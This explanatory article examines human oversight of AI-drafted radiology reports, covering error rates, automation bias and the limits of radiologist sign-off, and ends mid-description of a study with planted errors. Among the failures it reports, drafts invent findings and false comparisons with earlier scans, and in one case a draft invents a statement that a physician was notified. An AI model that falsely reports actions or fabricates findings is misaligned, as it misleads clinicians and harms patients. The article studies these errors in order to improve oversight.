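# Human oversight of AI-drafted radiology reports in high-stakes decisions

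## What does a radiology report decide, and where does AI write part of it?

Radiology uses images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), to diagnose and monitor disease. A radiologist, a doctor who specializes in reading these images, writes a report interpreting them. The clinician who requested the scan uses the report to decide what to do for the patient. In some hospitals, artificial intelligence (AI) software now writes part of the report. An AI draft is report text (findings, an impression or a recommendation) that an AI system produces before a radiologist signs it.

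Hospitals want software that drafts reports because they are short of radiologists' time. The UK needs 2,300 more clinical radiologists to meet current demand, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*. In the United States, outpatients' wait for an interpretation more than doubled between 2014 and 2023, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). A draft saves time only if the radiologist does less than before, so its usefulness depends on which parts of the work a radiologist can safely skip.

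### One CT scan, from request to treatment

Suppose a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with abdominal pain, and her doctor requests a CT scan. The request should state the clinical question, but it often does so poorly. In *Decoding collaboration obstacles*, a survey of neuroradiologists and the specialists they work with, 18 of 21 neuroradiologists reported low to moderate satisfaction with the clinical information they received. A radiographer then takes the images. The hospital's PACS stores and displays them, and a separate system, the RIS, manages requests, worklists and reports. The scan joins a worklist, the queue from which radiologists take their next case.

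The radiologist opens the images, compares them with any earlier scans and dictates the findings, which describe what is visible, usually organ by organ. The report ends with the impression, which gives the conclusions and often recommends a next step. By signing off, the radiologist makes the report final and takes responsibility for its contents. In *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026) divide the workflow into nine stages, including billing, scheduling and follow-up, and point out that a fault at an early stage affects the later ones.

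The woman's care can then depend on one or two lines of the report. If the impression is appendicitis, she goes to a surgeon. If it is a probable bowel perforation, she may soon need intensive care, and the radiologist must tell the treating clinician at once because this is a critical finding, one where delay could cause serious harm. If it is a colon tumour that has spread to the liver, the report puts her cancer at an advanced stage and changes which treatments her doctors will offer.

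### Who looks at the images again?

Her doctor could check the report against the images, but hospital access logs suggest that many clinicians don't. Of the 8,143 musculoskeletal studies ordered at Johns Hopkins in September 2016, clinicians opened the report for 96.3% and the images for 48.1%, according to Health Imaging's *Do referring clinicians actually view MSK radiology reports?*. For CT, they opened only the report in 68.3% of cases. Even orthopaedists, who specialise in bones and joints, used the report alone 54.5% of the time. A second Johns Hopkins team found a similar gap in 7,438 studies of the brain, spine, head and neck, where clinicians opened the report for 85.7% and the images for 53.2%, according to Health Imaging's *Clinicians value radiology reports, radiologist's interpretation over images*.

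Logs cannot show which lines of a report anyone read, so researchers rely on surveys, which have the usual weaknesses. In *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*, Kassab, Bailly and colleagues (2026) received answers from 1,253 French physicians, most of them under 35, a response rate of 7.4%. Of the respondents, 17.4% read only the conclusion, and another 31.8% start with it and let it determine how they read the findings. More than half (55.7%) copy the conclusion word for word into the patient's record, where a later reader may have no way to tell whether a person or a program first wrote it. When the radiologist recommends further imaging, 86.4% follow the advice often or always.

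Some clinicians check the images themselves. In *Decoding collaboration obstacles*, 37 of 59 specialists always reviewed the images and another 20 usually did. In the audit logs of two record-sharing networks, analyzed in *Health Information Exchange Usage in Japan*, hospitals were the only kind of institution whose staff opened image lists more often than radiology reports. Half of the French physicians also go through the images with the radiologist before deciding in a life-threatening emergency. So a neurosurgeon may well catch an error that a family doctor would act on. But a hospital cannot rely on clinicians to catch errors by looking at the images, especially when the report goes to someone outside the specialty.

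Timing makes this worse, because many hospitals release a trainee's preliminary report before a senior radiologist has checked it and validated the final version. At a large South African teaching hospital, about half of clinicians read a report as soon as it appears, but consultants review the previous night's reports only in the morning, according to the *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*. In France, Kassab and colleagues found that 14.8% of physicians treat the preliminary report as final and only 1.7% leave it aside until a senior radiologist has validated it. The rest use it in the meantime, some after asking the trainee questions. A clinician can even read the preliminary report and never open the final one, a possibility that *An Important and Often Ignored Turnaround Time in Radiology* had to allow for in its design.

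All of this evidence is about human trainees, but clinicians seem unlikely to wait longer for sign-off on an AI draft if the hospital lets them see it beforehand. A correction the next morning is of little use to a patient who had an operation overnight.

### Where AI enters the path

The most common uses of AI in radiology don't produce report text. Every UK radiology department responded to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. Three-quarters of them used AI and 58% used it to help identify features on scans, but only 11% used it to draft reports, according to AuntMinnieEurope. Of the departments that used it for drafting, 24% found that it reduced workload, a higher share than for any other use of AI in radiology.

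Triage software flags images with a suspected urgent finding, such as bleeding in the brain, so that a radiologist reads them sooner. Hospitals use it routinely, and the gains vary a great deal with local working habits. In one deployment that Chendeb El Rai and colleagues cite, the median time to detect bleeding inside the skull fell from 512 minutes to 19. In another, which the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes, the mean turnaround for scans with a clot in the lung fell only from 59.9 minutes to 47.6. The same review cites a simulation with chest X-rays in which the average wait for critical findings fell, but the longest wait could grow unless the hospital added safeguards. An urgent scan that the software fails to flag may wait behind the flagged ones in the queue.

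Detection and diagnosis software works on the image itself, marking a suspected abnormality or estimating how likely a disease is. Such software is also in routine use, and new products keep arriving. In September 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a program that finds and localises suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down, because somebody has to check whether each detection is true.

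Other tools write the impression. The radiologist still reads the images and dictates the findings, and the software turns the dictation into an impression in that radiologist's usual wording. One such product, made by the company Rad AI, saves an average of about an hour in a nine-hour shift, according to Imaging Technology News. These tools are in routine use in the United States and spreading. Rad AI projects that its reporting products will reach 20% of the US market, or more than 80 million examinations a year, according to Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (2026). That forecast covers all of the company's reporting software, not just AI-written impressions.

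Other systems go much further and draft the whole report from the images. Harrison.ai's system uses the current scan, relevant earlier scans, the clinical history and previous reports to produce a complete draft for the radiologist to edit and approve. The company states in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that the product is for investigational use only. Aidoc's First Read, which drafts text from chest X-rays, also has the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation, which does not clear a product for sale.

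It is already hard to separate drafting tools that are on sale from those still under investigation. *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes Presto, which radiology practices have been able to buy since June 2026. Presto takes findings from the practice's chosen AI models and places them in the radiologist's own report template. A report on the screen may therefore mix sentences the radiologist dictated with sentences from several programs, and the radiologist needs to know which are which.

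HOPPR, the maker of Presto, calls it an agent, meaning software that carries out a series of steps by itself. Agents can move information between systems and write into hospital records. Another vendor, Jacobian, announced a major update on 30 November 2026 to its platform, which connects agents with imaging systems and draft reporting (Imaging Technology News, *Jacobian Announces Update to Agentic AI Platform*, 2026). Narrow agents like these are on the market. Chendeb El Rai and colleagues found that governance and prospective testing were both underdeveloped for agents that coordinate several stages of the path, so a hospital that installs one today has little evidence to rely on.

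The important difference for oversight is whether the radiologist has read the scan before seeing the AI text. With an impression tool, the radiologist has already read it and can compare the AI's wording with findings they still remember. A whole-report draft may appear before the radiologist has read the scan, and checking it properly then requires examining the images, which is the work the draft was supposed to shorten.

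### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Three numbers describe how a test performs, whether the test is a person or a program. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the test correctly identifies. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the test correctly clears. Prevalence is the share of all the patients tested who have the disease. Take a program with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, and run it on 1,000 scans in two hospitals:

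| Per 1,000 scans | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Missed | 10 | 1 |
| Patients without the disease | 900 | 990 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 8% |

The program is identical in both columns, but half of its flags are wrong where the disease is common, and eleven out of twelve are wrong where it is rare. Most diseases are uncommon, so any test is given to many healthy people and has many chances to raise a false alarm, according to Knowable Magazine. Chendeb El Rai and colleagues add that a model trained on patients with a high rate of disease may need a new threshold to work well at a hospital with a lower rate.

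The missed cases are a subtler problem. In the right-hand column, the program leaves 892 scans unflagged, and 891 of them are clear. A radiologist who works with it for a year will correctly learn that an unflagged scan is almost always clear, and will be poorly prepared for a scan where the program missed something.

The same arithmetic applies to a draft report. A sentence that rules out a clot in the lung is a negative test result, and a sentence that describes a clot is a positive one. A single report can contain dozens of such results, each with its own sensitivity and specificity, so a drafting system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of the sentence that sends a patient to surgery.

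### What can count as human oversight?

Vendors and hospitals often state that a radiologist reviews every draft. The amount of work behind that statement can vary enormously.

The minimum check is for the radiologist to read the text of the report. Reading the text alone is enough to catch an impression that contradicts the findings, or a mention of a prostate in a woman's report. It will not catch a fluent description of something absent from the images, which language models do produce.

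Verification means checking a statement against the images, earlier studies and the clinical record. It works well for catching false statements in the draft (commission errors) because the radiologist knows where to look. It works less well when the draft leaves out a relevant finding (an omission error), because the radiologist has no statement to check and must search the whole scan.

An independent read is an interpretation that the reader forms before seeing the AI output or another reader's opinion. It offers the best protection against being led by the draft, but it takes about as much time as reading without AI. Independence is also easy to lose. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* notes that when triage software moves a scan to the top of the list, the alert alone prevents a trainee from taking an unprompted first look.

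A hospital can also bring in a second reader. Breast screening programmes have long had two radiologists read each mammogram, and researchers have tested AI both as a replacement for some second readings and as an extra check after them. In a simulation with more than 280,000 examinations, the AI counted as the second reader whenever it agreed with the first radiologist, which cut second human readings by up to 87%. In a prospective study at several screening sites, the AI checked scans only after two radiologists had agreed not to recall the woman, and an arbitrator reviewed any it flagged. This extra check found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. A department could describe either design as "AI with double reading", whether it removes human checks or adds them.

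Hospitals can audit AI tools after radiologists have signed their reports. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI service compares AI tools' outputs with labels drawn from radiology reports, and hospitals can then investigate the cases that disagree, according to The ICE Community. An audit can reveal that a tool is getting worse, but too late for the patient whose report was wrong. This comparison also misses errors in AI drafts that radiologists accept, because the signed report will agree with the AI. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, suggests monitoring radiologists' behaviour as well. In Knowable Magazine, Kottler gives the example of a radiologist who accepts 99 of 100 results from a tool that is right 95% of the time, and says that somebody should talk to that radiologist.

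An ordinary sign-off requires one radiologist to review the draft, edit it where necessary and approve it. The clinician who receives the report cannot tell from the signature whether the radiologist spent ten minutes with the images or twenty seconds with the text. That may not matter much for many examinations, but it may matter a great deal when the next step is cancer staging, an operation or admission to intensive care, so an ordinary sign-off may not be enough for those decisions.

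## How often are AI-drafted reports wrong, and in what ways?

To measure a drafting system's errors, researchers must examine uncorrected drafts, because signed reports may already include radiologists' corrections. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, found no change in accuracy across 11,980 readings with AI drafts in live use. This could mean that the drafts were good or that radiologists corrected them.

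Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies of AI-drafted medical reports and judged none of them to be at low risk of bias. Of these studies, 36 covered chest X-rays, 11 covered CT and related scans, and 10 covered MRI. Few properly accounted for cases in which the system produced no usable report, so the published results probably look better than they should.

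### Chest X-rays

The most detailed count of errors comes from Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), who tested MAIRA-X in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*. Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic developed MAIRA-X using 2.4 million chest X-ray studies. It drafts the findings section and can use the patient's earlier images and reports. Nine radiologists judged the AI reports and the original radiologists' reports for 600 studies without knowing which were AI-drafted. Three radiologists reviewed each report, and the analysis covers the 561 studies with complete reviews. The researchers chose half of the 600 studies because the patients had lines or tubes, such as catheters and breathing tubes, which make an X-ray harder to report, and 62 of the other 300 also showed at least one. A critical error was one that could affect the patient's care or that the radiologist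 would need to tell the clinician about.

| Share of reports | MAIRA-X | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| At least one omission | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| At least one wrong sentence | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| A critical error | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| A critical error, after senior radiologists' review | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| Acceptable without changes | 79.3% | 84.6% |

MAIRA-X wrote wrong sentences about as often as radiologists did, but it left things out more than 1.5 times as often. A radiologist who only checks the sentences in the draft can therefore miss the type of error that MAIRA-X makes more often than radiologists do.

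For the fourth row, the three most senior radiologists re-examined every case that any reviewer had marked as critical. Both rates fell, but the radiologists' rate fell further, so MAIRA-X ended up with about two and a half times as many critical errors, though that ratio is based on small numbers. Any published error rate also depends partly on who reviews the reports. The reviewers here disagreed a great deal, and only one of the three noticed or objected to more than 80% of the errors.

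The model was particularly weak at reporting misplaced lines and tubes. Only 7.7% of the lines and tubes in the Mayo Clinic data were misplaced, so the model had few examples to learn from. Sharma and colleagues advise radiologists to check every reported placement against the image.

*Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model* (Hong, Ham and colleagues, 2025), a South Korean study, tested a model on 2,145 chest X-rays. Four radiologists each rated every AI report, and in 70.5% of these 8,580 ratings they would have endorsed the report as their own without changes, compared with 73.3% for radiologists' reports. The model detected 1,821 of 2,190 findings (83.2%) and missed 369, according to EMJ's *Generative AI Model Could Enhance Reporting of Chest Radiographs*.

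The systematic review by Huang and colleagues adds the error ratings from this study. Raters found a missed finding in 18.5% of ratings of AI reports and 17.8% for radiologists, and a false finding in 11.3% and 9.7%. (The review's text gives the false findings as 1,527 of 8,580, but the 971 in its table is the count that matches 11.3%.)

Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital tested KARA-CXR, Soombit.ai's model for drafting chest X-ray reports, in a study published in *Radiology* in September 2025. The X-rays came from 1,539 people, drawn from intensive care, an emergency department, health check-ups and a public set of outpatient images, according to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026). Seven thoracic radiologists found 88.4% of the AI reports and 89.2% of radiologists' reports acceptable with minor changes at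 most, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*. They found 66.8% of the AI reports and 75.7% of the radiologists' reports acceptable with no changes.

KARA-CXR was also more sensitive than the radiologists to abnormalities that needed follow-up (81.2% against 59.4%) but less specific (81.0% against 93.6%). If 200 of 1,000 patients had such an abnormality, the AI reports would pick up 162 of them and the radiologists' reports 119, but the AI reports would also raise 152 false alarms to the radiologists' 51. Whether the extra detections justify the extra false alarms depends on what happens after a false alarm, since an unnecessary operation is much worse for a patient than a repeat X-ray. The comparison with radiologists also left out the intensive care patients, for whom a mistake would be most urgent.

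The choice of model matters more than any of these gaps. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on the same X-rays from 478 emergency patients, who all had a CT scan that day. Three thoracic radiologists rated the reports blind. They found an unacceptable and clinically significant miss in 5.3% of ratings for AIRead, also from Soombit.ai, compared with 13.9% for radiologist-written reports and 16.8% to 43.0% for the other four models.

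AIRead's result is impressive, but there are reasons for caution. At least one author is affiliated with Soombit.ai. Residents wrote most of the human reports, and specialists wrote the rest during a national doctors' strike that increased their workload. However, some of the radiologists may have seen the CT scan before finishing their reports, which would have helped them.

Taken together, the studies show how little a figure for "acceptable" reports means without its definition:

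| System | What counted as acceptable | AI reports | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-X | No changes | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| Hong's model | No changes | 70.5% | 73.3% |
| KARA-CXR | No changes | 66.8% | 75.7% |
| KARA-CXR | Minor changes at most | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| AIRead | No changes | 58.2% | 43.5% |
| AIRead | Minor changes at most | 84.5% | 74.3% |
| Lingshu | Minor changes at most | 41.1% | 74.3% |

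Reviewers accepted between 43.5% and 84.6% of radiologists' own reports without changes. That range is wider than the gap between AI and human reports in most rows, and much of it must come from differences between reviewers and in local reporting style.

### Impressions written from a radiologist's findings

Drafting an impression is an easier task for AI because a radiologist has already read the scan. *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared three impressions for each of 200 CT reports from a cancer centre: the radiologist's own, one from Rad AI's custom model and one from a general-purpose language model. Four radiologists who had written the original reports, three other radiologists and three oncologists rated the impressions without knowing their source.

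The independent radiologists had no preference between the custom model's impressions and the originals. Both groups of radiologists disliked the general-purpose model's impressions, which averaged 75 words, compared with 41 for the originals. The oncologists, who would act on the impressions, had no significant preference among the three. All groups rated the likelihood of harm as low.

These results are encouraging but weak evidence that the impressions were correct. Agreement on correctness among raters in the same profession was close to chance, between −0.09 and 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several authors work for Rad AI, and they warn that expert ratings may underestimate rare but serious failures. The study also took the radiologist's findings as given, so it couldn't detect an impression that faithfully repeated a mistake in them.

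Invented content seems to be rarer when the software works from text. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), a language model rearranged existing reports into templates, and residents found unsupported content in 5 of 513 X-ray reports (1.0%) and 6 of 407 CT reports (1.5%). Among the 50 restructured reports of each type that least resembled their originals, the main problem was again omission, with the model copying the original text incompletely.

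### CT and MRI

AI drafts are considerably worse for CT and MRI studies, which can contain hundreds of images, than for chest X-ray studies, which contain one or two. Most cancer staging and much surgical planning depend on CT and MRI.

*Astra* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name trained on 90,678 chest and abdominal CT scans with their reports. On a measure of whether the draft named the right diseases, where a perfect score is 1, Astra scored 0.550 on one set of chest scans and 0.497 on a set of abdominal scans. HuluMed, a general medical model, scored 0.381 and 0.177 on the same sets. Astra was the best system in the comparison, but its drafts still disagreed with the radiologists' reports on a large share of diseases.

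The team's edits to Astra's training reports also affect oversight. They removed statements that something was absent and rewrote comparisons with earlier scans, so that the model would learn only from abnormalities visible on the current scan. This is sensible for training, but if a draft in that style doesn't mention a clot, the radiologist can't tell whether the software found the vessels clear or failed to assess them.

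In *MRI2Rep* (2026), two radiologists scored 40 AI-drafted liver MRI reports and 60 original ones without knowing which were which. They accepted 75% and 70% of the AI reports, compared with 95% and 100% of the originals. The system did worst with multiple lesions, which are common in patients whose cancer has spread. Its score for describing lesions, which penalizes both missed and false findings, fell from 38.4% with one lesion to 21.7% with two or more.

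Some models draft reports from only a small part of the scan. In the brain MRI set-up that *PerFact* (2026) examines, a vision-language model, which takes images and produces text, receives three of 496 slices. A small tumour on one of the other 493 can't appear in the draft unless another program finds it and passes on the result. When the researchers gave brain scans to models built for chest X-rays, the models wrote sentences about the chest. A radiologist would catch that immediately, but errors in a fluent, plausible brain report based on three slices are much harder to catch.

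Drafts can also be biased towards normal findings. In *Revisiting LLM Adaptation for 3D CT Report Generation* (2026), two clinicians scored 100 CT reports from three versions of a model. The most fluent version often reported normal findings regardless of what the scan showed.

### Six kinds of error, and whether the text reveals them

Radiologists and computer scientists usually sort draft errors into six standard categories. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) lists them as false findings, omissions, wrong locations, wrong severity, comparisons that don't belong, and omitted changes since an earlier scan. No category covers a change in certainty, which matters a great deal when a clinician chooses a treatment. The table below regroups the errors by what a reader could notice.

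| Error | Example | Can the text alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed finding | The draft describes a broken rib but not the collapsed lung beside it | Almost never |
| Invented finding | The draft reports a fracture in an intact bone | Only if the statement is impossible or contradicts another |
| Wrong side or level | The right kidney becomes the left | Only if the draft contradicts itself or the request |
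| Wrong size | A 9 mm nodule becomes 19 mm | Only if two measurements conflict |
| False comparison | "Unchanged" when there is no earlier scan | Only if the reader knows the patient's history |
| Changed certainty | "Possible metastasis" becomes "metastasis" | Only if the reader has the original wording |

Missed findings are the hardest errors to notice because a report that omits one still reads as complete. One report in the MAIRA-X study described a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) that had shrunk after treatment. It omitted a slight flattening of the heart's left edge, which suggested a tension pneumothorax, a form that can kill within minutes.

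Invented findings vary in how easy they are to spot. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study* describes a draft from the study by Hong and colleagues that correctly identified a broken collarbone missing from the radiologist's report. The same draft added a pneumothorax that none of the three reference radiologists saw, and mentioned a CT scan that the model had never received. The mention of a CT scan is easy to spot, but the pneumothorax is harder to catch, and a radiologist who has just confirmed the collarbone fracture may be inclined to trust it.

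In a more worrying case described by Lim and colleagues, a model given only an X-ray of a patient with a pneumothorax drafted a report that included an invented statement about communication with a physician. If a radiologist signed that report, anyone who read it might assume that someone had already made the urgent call to the physician.

There is much less evidence on how often drafts give the wrong side, level or size. False findings and omissions were the most frequent errors in the 148 chest X-ray studies that Bologna and colleagues used, but chest X-ray reports contain few measurements. Body CT reports contain many, so these results probably understate how often drafts get sizes wrong.

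False comparisons are common when a model has no earlier scan. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reports that physicians found an unsupported comparison in 8 of 22 drafts, though the assessment was small and not formally blinded. In the study by Lim and colleagues, MAIRA-2 had the most invented content, at 17.4% of ratings. It was designed to use earlier images and reports but received only the current X-ray, which may be why it wrote comparisons anyway. A clinician may cancel a follow-up scan because a draft describes a finding as "stable".

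The best evidence on errors of certainty comes from *RadMatch* (2026). The researchers had a language model rewrite chest and abdominal CT reports and plant up to seven errors in each. Radiologists recorded 1,582 errors, mostly invented findings and errors of certainty. Because these errors were planted, the count can't show how often an ordinary draft overstates a diagnosis, but it does show that radiologists notice such changes when they have a reference report to compare.

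The researchers intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists rated only 29% of the errors they logged that way. When a report misstates how certain a finding is, the importance of the error depends on what the clinician does next. "Possible liver metastasis" usually leads to another scan or a biopsy, whereas "liver metastasis" may lead a clinician to skip further testing and treat the cancer as advanced.

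A radiologist using an impression tool can catch lost hedging by checking the draft against their own findings, but a draft written directly from the images has no earlier wording to compare. Drafts can also add unwarranted doubt. In one case from Lim and colleagues, a large pneumothorax had visibly compressed the lung, and the model MedGemma listed tumour, infection, fluid or consolidation as possible explanations for the compressed part. MedGemma's reports had a median length of 275 words, compared with 5 for the radiologists' reports.

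Hospitals could use other software to check the text for errors, but it would share the limits in the table. In RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports*, two language models both flagged errors in 200 reports. Both reviewing radiologists confirmed the errors in 99 of those reports, and at least one did in 163. Even a perfectly accurate proofreader can't find a tumour that the draft never mentions if it sees only the text.

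### Why good averages hide dangerous errors

Developers often score a draft by how closely it matches a radiologist's report. The simplest methods count shared words. "There is a small left pneumothorax" and "There is a small right pneumothorax" share five of their six words, but a surgeon who acted on the wrong one would put a drain into the wrong side of the chest. *Beyond Fluency* (Palau, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in reports on MRI of the lower spine, which could score well if they were fluent, despite clinically meaningful errors.

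Newer methods use a language model to compare an AI draft with the radiologist's report and count the errors. Bologna and colleagues found that these scores match radiologists' judgements better overall than older scores do, but tend to miscount errors such as omissions, where MAIRA-X differed most from radiologists. Both older and newer scores assume the radiologist's report is correct. About 15% of the original reports in the MAIRA-X study contained at least one error, and a draft that repeated the error would score better than one that corrected it.

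Clear writing does not show that a report is accurate. In the comparison by Lim and colleagues, reviewers rated the language of Lingshu's reports as clear 88.0% of the time, against 78.1% for radiologists' reports. Yet Lingshu had the highest rate of serious misses and detected none of the nine pneumothoraces.

Asking radiologists whether a draft is acceptable avoids the problem with wording, but an average acceptability rate can still hide errors on rare findings. Among the 478 emergency patients in that study, nine had a pneumothorax, seven had an aortic aneurysm and one had free air in the abdomen, which can mean a perforated bowel. Neither the five models nor the radiologists reported the free air, partly because it is hard to see on a chest X-ray. At that rate, a test set of 1,000 patients would include about two with free air, and missing both would lower a system's acceptability rate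 by only 0.2 percentage points.

A perfect result on so few cases is weak evidence of a low miss rate. The next table assumes that a system misses none of the cases in a test set of 1,000 studies, and gives the highest true miss rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence.

| Share of patients with the condition | Cases in 1,000 studies | True miss rate could be as high as | Studies needed for 100 cases |
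|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 3.6% | 1,000 |
| 2% | 20 | 16.8% | 5,000 |
| 1% | 10 | 30.8% | 10,000 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 84.2% | 50,000 |

When a condition affects one patient in a hundred, a test may include so few cases that a system could find them all and still miss three in ten cases in practice. AIRead found seven of nine pneumothoraces, which is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 40% to 97%.

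Researchers can get around this by collecting rare cases. Hong and colleagues' model found 181 of the 190 pneumothoraces in their test set, which puts its true miss rate between roughly 3% and 9%, a range narrow enough to be useful to a hospital. But disease is more common in these enriched test sets than on an ordinary worklist, so they overstate how often the system's positive findings will be right in routine use. A hospital needs tests on both enriched and ordinary sets of cases, but will struggle to find either for perforated bowels or new metastases on CT.

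## Do radiologists catch the errors in an AI draft?

If a hospital holds AI drafts back until sign-off, an error in a draft reaches the clinician only when the radiologist leaves it in. Much of the research on how often that happens starts from an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The grade largely decides whether the woman has a biopsy, an early follow-up scan or nothing further. An AI system suggested a grade for each mammogram, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the results:

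| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the AI was right | Correct grades when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence. More experienced radiologists were less prone to it here, but when the AI's grade was wrong, even the most experienced group graded incorrectly more than half the time.

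The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to draft reports. Few hospitals would keep software that was wrong in 30% of cases. The table also compares correct advice with incorrect advice, so part of the gap comes from correct advice improving the grades. A radiologist can also accept one sentence of a draft and delete the next, which isn't possible with a single BI-RADS grade.

The effect also occurs outside mammography. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable. In another experiment, a pathology tool improved its users' results overall but led them into errors on hard cases.

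Readers also trust better software more. In a 2023 study by Chang Min Park and colleagues in Seoul, readers read chest X-rays first alone and then with AI. A highly accurate program raised their sensitivity from 0.53 to 0.63 and their specificity from 0.88 to 0.94, while a less accurate one did not improve either, according to Imaging Technology News (2023). Park told RSNA that people are more susceptible to an AI that performs well. This is usually sensible, but it suggests that radiologists will check a drafting system less closely as it improves.

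### A correct finding with the wrong recommendation

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a written report. Twenty radiology residents in Turkey worked through 15 invented breast cases, of which five were benign, five intermediate and five malignant. Each case described the patient and the imaging findings in words, without images. A language model wrote the cases, and two breast radiologists edited them and agreed on the right answers.

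Each case also included an AI estimate of cancer risk, with a short interpretation. The researchers made two versions of every case, one with an appropriate estimate and one with an estimate that differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points. They randomly assigned each resident to one of two sets of cases, so each resident saw both right and wrong estimates and never saw the same case twice. For every case, the resident chose a BI-RADS grade and a next step: annual screening, short-term follow-up, additional imaging or biopsy.

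| Residents and task | Correct when the AI estimate was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 20, grade | 72.7% | 62.0% |
| All 20, next step | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Years 1–3, grade | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Years 1–3, next step | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Years 4–5, grade | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Years 4–5, next step | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Almost all of the harm occurred among the ten junior residents. In the malignant cases, they chose the right next step 23 times out of 25 when given a fitting estimate and 12 times out of 25 when given a wrong one. They often followed the wrong estimates despite giving them a median trustworthiness rating of only 3 out of 5. The senior residents gave them a median rating of 1.

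When residents saw a wrong AI estimate, they still chose the right grade 93 times, but in 19.4% of those cases they changed the next step to follow the AI. This result matters most for oversight because a hospital that checked only the findings would have passed these cases, even though the recommendation was wrong.

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues conclude that residents defer to the estimate more readily when choosing the next step than when grading. They compare the 19.4% with 4.3% for the opposite mismatch, a wrong grade with the right next step. However, the 4.3% does not fit the study's own totals. Of the 150 answers given with a wrong estimate, 101 had the right next step and 93 had the right grade. A wrong grade with the right next step must therefore have occurred eight more times than the reverse, and so at least eight times (5.3%). Some of the 19.4% may also be mistakes the residents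 would have made with a correct estimate.

However, wrong estimates lowered accuracy on the next step by 16.7 percentage points and on the grade by 10.7, so a draft's recommendation is still worth checking separately from its findings.

The senior residents' results may be too reassuring. The cases gave them correct, written findings, so a trained reader could see that the AI's number didn't fit. A radiologist checking a draft made from images has to find the contrary evidence in the scan. The residents also answered an online form in their own time, without a worklist to get through.

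In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents each graded real mammograms of 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later, they saw the AI output beside their earlier answers and could revise those answers. They changed the grade in 9.7% of the 2,230 readings and their confidence in 19.2%. Their sensitivity for suspicious findings, measured against the consensus of two experts, rose from 72.0% to 82.3%.

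No group did a second reading without AI, so some of that gain may come from looking twice. When residents changed only their confidence, they cited trust in the AI as the reason 83.4% of the time, according to Dusunceli Atman and colleagues. So the AI often made them more confident in an answer without making them look at the image again.

### Errors planted in draft reports

Few researchers have planted errors in radiology drafts and then asked radiologists to finish the reports. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) did so in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, a pilot with one qualified radiologist, two residents and 20 chest CT scans. The readers started about half of their reports from a standard template for a normal chest and the rest from a simulated AI draft. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the findings in the original reports, and the researchers had it add one to three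 errors, including false findings and omissions, to half of them. An independent radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

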